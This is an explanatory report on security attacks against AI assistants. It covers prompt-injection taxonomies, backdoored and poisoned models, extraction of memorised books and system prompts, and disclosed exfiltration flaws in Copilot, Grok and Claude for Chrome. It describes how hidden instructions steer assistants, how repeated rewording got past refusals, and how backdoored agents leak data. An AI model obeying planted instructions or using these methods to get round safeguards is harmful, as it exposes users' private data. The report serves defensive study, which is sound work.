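Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI first by the attacker's goal and then by the access the attacker needs. The goals are to stop a system from working (availability), make it work wrongly (integrity), get at private information (privacy) and get round the owner's restrictions (misuse). The same technique can therefore appear under several goals. An email to the mailbox assistant could set it an endless task (availability), make it leave out the bank's warning (integrity) or get it to forward invoices (privacy).

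This part of the taxonomy has no separate class for adversarial examples. It lists automated search as one technique for attacks by the user and as one way to write an indirect injection. The part on predictive AI, which covers systems such as image classifiers, has a separate class for adversarial examples, called evasion.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, instead publishes a ranked list of ten risks for application developers. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the list by the security company Invicti, prompt injection ranks first, the software supply chain fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. The ranking combines a vote among practitioners with records of incidents.

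OWASP and NIST disagree about whether every jailbreak is a prompt injection. SC Media reports that OWASP defines prompt injection as any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes every jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, define it more narrowly as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted. If someone jailbreaks a model on their own computer with no system prompt, that is prompt injection under OWASP's definition but not under NIST's, because there is no trusted text for the input to be joined to.

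IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls injection and jailbreaking different techniques that people often confuse. NIST uses the term "jailbreak" inconsistently. Its glossary defines a jailbreak as something the system's main user does, but its section on indirect injection includes jailbreaks that outsiders plant in documents. The narrower definition of injection is more useful for choosing a defence, because separating instructions from data might stop a hostile email but won't stop an attack by a user, whose messages are supposed to be instructions.

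OWASP and NIST also classify poisoned reference material differently. Many assistants search a knowledge base of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's context. The software converts each passage into an embedding, as a model does with a token, so that it can search by meaning. OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* counts tampering with embedding data as data poisoning, along with tampering with training data. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues puts knowledge base poisoning under indirect injection. NIST's classification better matches how the problem is fixed, because a firm can delete a bad document from its knowledge base, which it can't do with a document a model has already learned from.

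Vassilev and colleagues also leave out failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. OWASP's list includes misinformation, which Invicti illustrates with a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report about it. OWASP has also had a separate list for agents since December 2025, whereas NIST discusses agents within the same taxonomy. Someone counting attacks in the same incidents would get different totals under the two schemes.

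### Three ways to combine them

An attacker can use automated search to write a prompt injection. In *Imprompter* (2024), Fu and colleagues used a model's weights to search for text that would make an assistant pick out the personal information in a user's conversation and send it to the attacker's server. The text was obfuscated, so a person who saw it could not tell what it was for. The attack worked in nearly 80% of end-to-end tests on LeChat, a public assistant made by the French company Mistral.

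Search can also find reusable strings that make a model more likely to carry out whatever instruction comes with them. Vassilev and colleagues describe one such method, Neural Exec, and some of its strings still work after a retrieval system has cut a document into pieces and filtered them. But Hofer and colleagues found that injections produced by search rarely worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the LeChat figure is a poor guide to newer assistants. Alizadeh and colleagues' plainly worded injections show that an attacker may not need a search.

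Poisoned training data can make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. If an attacker could add fine-tuning examples in which the assistant obeys instructions in a document, those examples would work against the training that ranks the user's instructions higher. This would be data poisoning without a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. Any outsider could then exploit the weakness, not just the person who planted it.

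A backdoor can also open a channel for injected text. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned agents to respond to a trigger based on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. When the trigger appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent this out in what looked like an ordinary search request. The attacker controlled the search results that came back and could use them to steer the agent and the conversation towards revealing more, which kept the leak going over many turns. This is a laboratory result, and the attacker must be able to fine-tune the agent that the victim uses.

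In the third combination, a document supplies the trigger for a backdoor that is already in the model. The attacker sends an email containing a phrase that means nothing to anyone else, and the phrase activates the backdoor when the assistant reads the email. The trigger reaches the model by the same route as a prompt injection, but it is not strictly one because the email contains no instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would therefore find none.

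Supplying the trigger in a document gives the attacker more control over when the backdoor activates, but it may make the attack less reliable. In Hu and colleagues' finished agents, the rare string that an attacker would have to deliver worked far less often than the trigger that occurs in ordinary text. The attacker also has to poison a model that the victim will use and then get that model to read the trigger.

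### Are these attacks harder to study than attacks on classifiers?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on language models may spend another decade without meaningful progress. They compare it with the standard problem for image classifiers. If x is a picture, x′ the altered version and f(x) the label, the attacker succeeds when

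|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i, and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The first condition limits what the attacker may do and the second defines success, so researchers can compare defences on equal terms. Even this problem remains largely unsolved.

Attacks on language models usually meet neither condition. Any text might make a model misbehave, so there is no natural limit on the input, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output. Rando and colleagues point out that judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, and that an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A defence could also use the same judge to block bad answers, which would guarantee it a perfect score.

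Prompt injection is a good test of the argument because its success is the easiest of the three attacks' to define. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal is often clear, and Hofer and colleagues could check whether the agent had sent an email to a particular address without using a judge. Success is harder to define when the injection stays close to the user's task, because people may disagree about whether the altered answer is wrong. When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, whether an added item is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user meant to authorise.

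The lack of a limit on inputs is a more serious problem. The models that Gong and colleagues tested looked far safer when the injected instructions were unrelated to the task than when they were close to it. Either result alone would be misleading, and nobody knows how the models would do against a third kind of injection.

Two complaints that Rando and colleagues made in early 2025 are now partly out of date. They wrote that people were still better than programs at finding the worst attacks, so defenders could not search for strong attacks automatically. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human writers on one set of injection scenarios. They also wrote that few open models worked well as agents, which made experiments hard to repeat. Hofer and colleagues have since run theirs on several open Qwen models. Experiments on closed products are still hard to repeat because companies update the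 products without notice. For example, anyone who now repeats Pulipaka and colleagues' memory attacks on the ChatGPT website may be testing a different system.

Newer models resist more attacks, which some researchers take as evidence of progress. Rando and colleagues reply that resisting the average attack is different from resisting the worst one. Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 support this distinction, because single attempts seldom succeeded but repeated attempts succeeded on many more of the tasks.

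For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend choosing narrow problems with formal definitions, as the image researchers did. Zverev and colleagues came close to this when they tested how well ASIDE separates instructions from data, and their test lets researchers compare designs fairly. But the test uses unrelated instructions. Meta-SecAlign-70B nearly always resisted instructions of this kind, yet it still made many of the errors that Gong and colleagues requested in subtler injections. A model can therefore score well on a narrow test while most of the practical problem remains unsolved.

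## Getting a model to reveal its training data and instructions

Extraction means getting a model to reveal information it already holds. If the firm behind the mailbox assistant had fine-tuned its model on old customer emails, an attacker might get the assistant to repeat some of them, or to print its system prompt. The emails would come from the model's weights, and the system prompt from its context. An attack that sends the user's current mail to an outsider is exfiltration, which doesn't depend on what the model has memorised.

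### Why models memorise some text

In pretraining, a model gets better at predicting text mostly by learning patterns that apply to many texts, but learning the exact words also helps when the same passage appears many times. The probability that the model outputs the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces a 50-token passage word for word about 60% of the time, compared with about once in a quadrillion attempts if each has a probability of 0.5.

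*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. On this definition, a model memorises text during training, whether or not anyone extracts it.

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and larger models memorise more. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that passages with many copies in the training data were easier to extract. They also generated a billion tokens from each of two versions of Meta's LLaMA. The 65-billion-parameter version produced 2.9 million distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter version produced about 630,000. A smaller open model, GPT-Neo 6B, could produce nearly a gigabyte of its training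 text, which the researchers estimated took up about a tenth of the model's capacity.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduced the total only slightly in the models the researchers tested. They think the method was too coarse, since it can miss repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ.

### Telling memory from invention

A model can invent a convincing news story or phone number, so researchers have to match its output to a real source. If the training data is public, they can search it. The data behind commercial models is secret, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text and searched that instead.

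They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. They chose that length by comparing news articles with datasets compiled before the articles appeared. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's standard minimum.

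This check misses text that is not in the comparison data. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 samples of ChatGPT's output and found 150, while the automatic search had found 70.

The opposite error is to count text as extracted when the model hadn't memorized it. Cooper points out that a chatbot that repeats a sentence from its prompt has only copied it. To help detect such errors, researchers use a negative control: they run the same test on a text published after the model was trained, so any apparent extraction must be false.

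### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue random snippets of text, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a memorised sequence. They then found an unusual kind of request that made the model drop its conversational style and produce text resembling its pretraining data.

With $200 of queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data word for word, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised ones in 16.9%. About 86% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details really did.

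Training the model as an assistant had hidden this text without removing it. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they had already extracted from it, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot could have concluded that it was safe.

The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in its product on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them to reduce the problem. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

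The attack produced personal details of dozens of people, but the attacker couldn't choose whose. The check could confirm only text that was already public somewhere, so it couldn't measure how much private text the model would have revealed.

### Recovering whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) later looked for much longer passages in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. Most models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Given the book's first few words, it could produce nearly the whole text. These were laboratory tests on models without the safeguards of a commercial chatbot.

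Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried four commercial models. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers varied the wording of the request until one version worked. They measured success as

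share recovered = m / |B|

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number that the model reproduced in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Attempts to get past the refusal | Share recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
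| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it revealed more text when they started again from later chapters and retried after refusals. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the text.

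Harry Potter was also an unusually easy target. They tried 13 older books, most chosen because Llama had memorised them well, but most experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which were still in copyright in the US. As a negative control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none could continue it.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers of these flaws in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

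### A dispute over fine-tuned models

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They reported that, when given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

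Cooper argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. It counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, and ordinary English produces many such matches by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories. They said this led to almost no extraction, but the model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They did not run the test on books published after the models' training.

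Cooper helped develop the rival measure that Ahmed and colleagues used, but a later version of Liu and colleagues' paper largely supports the objection to the headline figure. In the tests on other authors, the average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches longer than 50 words, which is less than 3% of the text of an average book. The evidence is still strong for some books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of it in matches of more than 50 words, which chance can't explain. Liu and colleagues also found that a summary's similarity to the original passage hardly predicted how much text the model reproduced.

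The results for GPT-4o and Gemini are disclosed flaws, because the researchers used the companies' own fine-tuning services. They also support the 2023 finding that later training hides memorised text. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version reproduced much less, but fine-tuning it on Murakami's writing brought most of the missing text back.

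### What this means for copyright

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of what they learn from, and Google said that a model contains no copy of its training data. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a model that can produce nearly all of a novel from its opening lines. But the results don't show that models store all their training data, either. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that average memorization rates settle little in a lawsuit, because copyright concerns particular works.

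Courts have so far disagreed on how copyright applies to these models. According to Ahmed and colleagues, US judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI has appealed.

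More than a hundred lawsuits are pending in the US. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though both consider this result unsatisfactory as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several such cases. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of Harry Potter, because a prompt of a few words is enough to make the model start reciting it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case, because extracting the book took hundreds of attempts and cost far more than buying it.

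Cost also affects whether extracted text could replace sales of the original. Cooper estimates that Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000. The extracted fragments were out of order, so someone would need the book to put them together.

### Why system prompts leak

A system prompt stays in the model's context throughout the conversation, so the model can easily copy it. Developers often instruct the model to keep the prompt secret, but this only makes disclosure less likely. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) attributes successful attacks to models not reliably prioritizing the system prompt over a user's message. It cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. Attackers could extract the system prompt from 92.2% of them.

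The best-known early case came in February 2023, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to print its instructions, which included its internal codename, Sydney. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained similar text in a different way. Microsoft then confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

In November 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted what appeared to be the full system prompt and tool definitions for Claude Fable 5.2, on the day Anthropic released the model. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the text had 953,659 characters. About a third of it described 128 tools. This case counts as an attack in use because Pliny took text from a live product and published it, though it doesn't show harm to users.

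A model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones, so a supposed leak needs to be confirmed. Getting the same long text by different methods in separate conversations is good evidence that it is real, and confirmation from the developer is better. Text leaked from Claude can also be compared with Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which lists the core prompts for its website and mobile apps. The prompt for Fable 5.2 had only 31,881 characters, so it could confirm at most a small part of Pliny's text. According to the article, Pliny got the text from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may also explain some of the difference.

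OWASP has listed system prompt leakage as a separate risk and advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. A password in the prompt can leak even if nobody asks for it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which researchers told eight commercial models to protect a secret number, then gave them harmless prompts about other things. The number influenced the answers enough for the researchers to recover secrets from them, although this was harder with some models than others. They also recovered complete Social Security numbers from an agent built to resemble a commercial product.

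Protecting the prompt may also leave other internal information exposed. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a disclosed flaw that a security test found in a company's customer support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt, but when asked to reply in a different format, it revealed internal documents, the details of its tool calls and the output of its safety classifier. El Yadini concludes that only filtering the output reliably fixes the flaw. A password is safer if it stays out of the model's context and is held by ordinary software that acts for the model.

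### Stealing a customer's fine-tuning data

A backdoor can turn memorisation into a way to steal data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious publisher. Before releasing a model, they trained it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. A customer would then fine-tune the model on private data and offer it to the public. The publisher could use the secret instruction to recover the customer's queries, even though the model had not yet seen them when the publisher added the backdoor.

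This works because the model learns to connect the instruction with training queries in general. After the model is fine-tuned on new queries, the same instruction makes it output those. For the mailbox assistant, they might be the old customer emails.

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from public datasets. Under realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly. If they already knew all the words that queries began with, the figure rose to 94.9% in the largest model. Some of this was ordinary memorisation, since in one test on a 7-billion-parameter model they recovered 9.1% of the queries without a backdoor and 39.6% with one.

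The backdoor did not reduce the models' scores on general tests. A customer might detect it by asking the model to repeat its training data, but this failed when the secret instruction was meaningless text. Fine-tuning for longer could make the leak worse. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what a model learns from any one example, reduced the leak but made the model much less useful.

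This is a laboratory result, and the attack requires the customer to fine-tune the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Training it to predict only the answers should make the attack much less effective, because fine-tuning would then do little to make the model memorise the queries.

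## Sending users' inputs and files to outsiders

The mailbox assistant opens the office worker's new emails every morning, so an outsider who wants those emails only has to get the assistant to send them. Whether this exfiltration is possible depends largely on what the firm has connected the model to.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

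- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The mailbox assistant has all three. Suppose a stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant, and a colleague sends one containing a customer's account number. When the office worker makes a routine request for the morning's summary, both emails enter the context, and the assistant follows the stranger's instructions and sends the stranger the account number.

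The firm could prevent this theft by removing any one of the conditions. If it connected the assistant only to a mailbox for public enquiries, the assistant might still follow the stranger's instructions, but it would have no account number to send. If the assistant read only mail written inside the firm, the stranger's text would not reach it unless a colleague forwarded it. If the assistant could only show plain text on the worker's screen, it might still write a misleading summary, but the account number would stay inside the firm.

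Each of these changes also makes the assistant less useful, so developers look for designs that remove a condition for only part of a task.

Willison prefers removing a condition to buying a filter, and is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If a filter had an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, an attacker who sent 14 different emails would have about an even chance of getting at least one through.

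The conditions apply to the whole system, so a user can create the danger by combining tools that are harmless on their own. Willison worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub, a site for sharing code, offered an MCP tool that could read public issues, which anyone can file. The tool could also read the user's private code and publish it in proposed changes.

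### Routes out

Many of these thefts carry the data in an ordinary web address. When a program requests an address, the server receives everything written in it. If an assistant puts an account number into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker gets the number as soon as a program opens that address.

A link sends data only if the user clicks it, but the program displaying the assistant's reply may fetch an image from another server automatically. An assistant with a browsing tool can open the address itself. An assistant can also leak data without a specially written address, by forwarding a message if it can send mail, or by making any other tool call whose result an outsider can see.

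An assistant that can't contact outsiders could still persuade a user to do so. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a disclosed flaw at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. As in Gong and colleagues' banking test, the injected instructions were in the description of a small transfer, here €0.02. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could then deliver a convincing phishing message.

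Willison lists 17 earlier demonstrations of data theft in real products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, including the Imprompter attack on LeChat. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This kind of fix works even if the model is as easy to mislead as before, but it has to block every route.

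### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works across Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, built a working attack on it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked.

An outsider sends an employee one email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about their work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal messages and files. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts the most sensitive details from its context into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the outsider's server. The employee sees what looks like a broken image.

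Reddy and Gujral call this a zero-click attack because the employee never has to click on anything the attacker supplied. The employee does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a restriction on where images could load from, but Aim Labs got past all three.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. In the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, Microsoft rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft counts the damage as reaching beyond Copilot. Both estimate how serious an attack would be, whether or not one took place. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation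 as "none" three days after the flaw became public. Reddy and Gujral also report that Microsoft had no evidence of real attacks.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in service. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, so it counts as a disclosed flaw rather than an attack in use.

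### Copilot flaws that needed one click

In 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed three flaws in Microsoft's assistants, each of which an attacker could exploit by getting a user to click once on a link that looked legitimate. The best documented are SearchLeak, published in June, and CoSnitch, published in August.

SearchLeak affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker would plant a link to a genuine Microsoft address. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), one click could have sent the attacker emails, calendar details and files that Copilot had indexed, without the user typing a request or a password. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw, which Microsoft has since mitigated, as a form of command injection that let an unauthorised attacker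 obtain information over a network. SearchLeak is another flaw with no known victim, as the published account covers only what an attacker could have taken.

CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise, as Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) calls the affected product Copilot Personal, UNU (the United Nations University) also describes it as the consumer version, and Microsoft's advisory lists it as Copilot Web. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether its files were at risk, although an employee may have connected a work account to the consumer product.

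In this case the link contained instructions for Copilot. When a signed-in user clicked it, Copilot followed the instructions as if the user had typed them, even if the user closed the page immediately. Copilot could search any account the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, it found a recent email containing a password. Varonis also showed Copilot sending data from the inbox to an outside server by opening a web address that contained the data.

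Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 8.8. It reported that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it. Varonis had seen no exploitation either.

CoSnitch is a borderline case of prompt injection. The instructions came from an outsider, but the model received them as a message from the user, whose instructions it is meant to follow. Training the model to distrust text in emails and web pages would not have helped, because the software had already labelled the outsider's text as the user's. The fix had to stop a link from submitting a message without the user's agreement.

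### A web page that wrote to Copilot's memory

Varonis also found a way to change what Copilot remembered about a user. The researchers put instructions in a web page where visitors would not see them, then asked Copilot to summarise the page. Copilot read the hidden instructions and saved the researchers' text to its long-term memory. The summary it returned looked normal. The user had to ask for the summary but did not have to click on anything or approve the new memory.

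Varonis warns that a false memory could make Copilot forward its later output, but the demonstration did not send any data out. It showed only the change to the memory, which is a disclosed flaw, and a milder effect in which Copilot played down a known security flaw.

Varonis says that such a memory persists "forever", but that the user can delete it in Copilot's settings. It also says that the usual responses to a break-in, such as changing the password and signing out of every device, do not remove the false memory. Varonis reported this flaw to Microsoft together with the one-click theft, and Microsoft released the fixes on the same day. Varonis knew of no victims.

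### Grok and the user's conversation

Two days after the CoSnitch report, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) described an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The researchers planted instructions in a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok followed the instructions and opened a web address that contained the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in that conversation. The user saw no warning and did not have to approve anything.

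The attack took only the prompts from the conversation in which Grok read the page, although the report's subtitle refers to leaked "chat histories". Those prompts can still be very private. In the demonstration, the researchers used made-up text in which the user discussed their health.

xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair and did not answer two later messages. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the attack as a controlled proof of concept and not a confirmed mass breach. It is therefore a disclosed flaw, and a more serious one than most because the researchers published it before xAI had fixed it. They withheld the working text of the attack.

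Adversa AI used a related technique to get Google's Gemini to produce material that its safety filters normally block. But The Register reports that the technique can't steal data from Gemini, because code that Gemini runs has no access to outside websites. The attack therefore lacks the third condition, a way to send the data out.

Ars Technica compares vendors' protections against prompt injection to a guardrail on a dangerous bend that engineers should have banked. The comparison fits filters that try to recognise hostile text, but it fits less well for a system with no connection to the outside.

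Grok had leaked data before. Willison's list includes a December 2024 finding by the security blog Embrace The Red, *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. The attack planted instructions in an image that the user asked Grok to analyse. It worked on the first attempt against three consenting Grok users and sent out chat messages and internet addresses. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact. Meanwhile, xAI had begun to include each user's name, account handle and region in the system prompt, which gave an attacker more to steal in every conversation.

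### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

An outsider can hijack an assistant without getting it to follow any text the outsider wrote. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the company Manifold Security had found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on pages in the user's browser.

The attacker needs another extension in the same browser, with permission to run code on Claude's website. That extension forges a click on a button, and Claude for Chrome, which does not check whether a person made the click, starts one of nine tasks that Anthropic wrote in advance. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, their calendar, or their latest Google document and its comments. In the default mode, the user has to approve the task, but in the "Act without asking" mode, it runs immediately.

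Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's scheme. That use of the term is too broad, because the attacker supplies no text. The instructions are Anthropic's own, and the model is right to treat them as a legitimate request, but the user never made it. The Hacker News attributes the bug to the extension, not the model, and the attack works whichever Claude model the user selects. Making the model better at resisting injections would therefore not stop it. Manifold believes that one line of code that rejects clicks made by a program would close this path.

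In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) groups the finding with three others from July as examples of one shared flaw. In all four cases, an agent with access to private accounts became exploitable, but a developer who treated the forged click as a language problem would repair the wrong component. David C's term for prompt injection, "confused deputy", fits both kinds of attack. The company LayerX had already applied it to ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw in the same extension.

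ClaudeBleed had let other extensions give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded by limiting them to the nine fixed tasks, which The Hacker News calls a real improvement. When Manifold reported the forged click, Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it described as still "open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found that the flaw was still present in a version released in July.

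The demonstration showed that an outsider could start the task, but to steal the mail, the attacker would still need a way to collect it after Claude had read it. The flaw has been disclosed and has no known victims. It shows why access to private data should have its own limits, even where no hostile text can reach the model.

### Repair times and known victims

The time that each flaw stayed open varied widely.

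| Flaw | Reported to the vendor | Repair | Time open after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| CoSnitch, including the memory flaw | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Grok, 2026 | 3 June 2026 | None by 19 August 2026 | At least 11 weeks |
| Claude for Chrome | 21 May 2026 | None by 14 July 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

The public learned of EchoLeak and CoSnitch only after the vendor had fixed each flaw. Waiting for the fix protects users from people who would copy the attack, but not from anyone who finds the flaw independently before then.

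No real victim is known in any of these cases. The only users outside the research teams whose data is known to have been sent out are the three volunteers in the 2024 Grok test. The lack of known victims is better evidence that no attacks happened for some products than for others. Microsoft runs the servers that Copilot uses and can look for signs of an attack, whereas xAI has published nothing about whether it looked. These thefts are also hard for a victim to notice. Varonis points out that when Copilot sends data out by opening a web address, the request looks the same as any other page request.

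*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The emails are evidence that attackers are using prompt injection, but they do not show that any assistant obeyed the instructions.

Many such attempts may fail. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to steal the contents of a secret file from a real email assistant. The assistant met all three of Willison's conditions because it could read the file, receive email from anyone, and reply. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some impersonating an administrator or inventing an emergency, but the secret never leaked.

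This assistant was not easy to trick, although Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three features. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection. But the test was easier for it than a real attack would be. The assistant had explicit orders not to reveal the file. It was also told not to reply to emails, so the attackers got almost no feedback to help them improve. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that it was probably taking part in a security exercise. For a while it also processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest.

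Even 6,000 failures don't rule out a small chance of success. If each email had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of succeeding, all 6,000 would still fail about 5% of the time. An attacker who can send the same email to a million mailboxes could benefit from a much lower success rate.

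## Spreading content and passing from system to system

An attacker can influence many people by planting one text where their assistants will read it. If a newsletter contains a line telling assistants to recommend a certain product, every assistant that obeys gives worse advice, but the line does not spread beyond the newsletter. The attacker could instead write an email that gets a mailbox assistant to copy it into its user's next message, which would carry it to the assistants of people the attacker had never contacted. Companies, academics and propagandists have planted text for AI systems to read, but the published evidence on text that copies itself comes from experiments.

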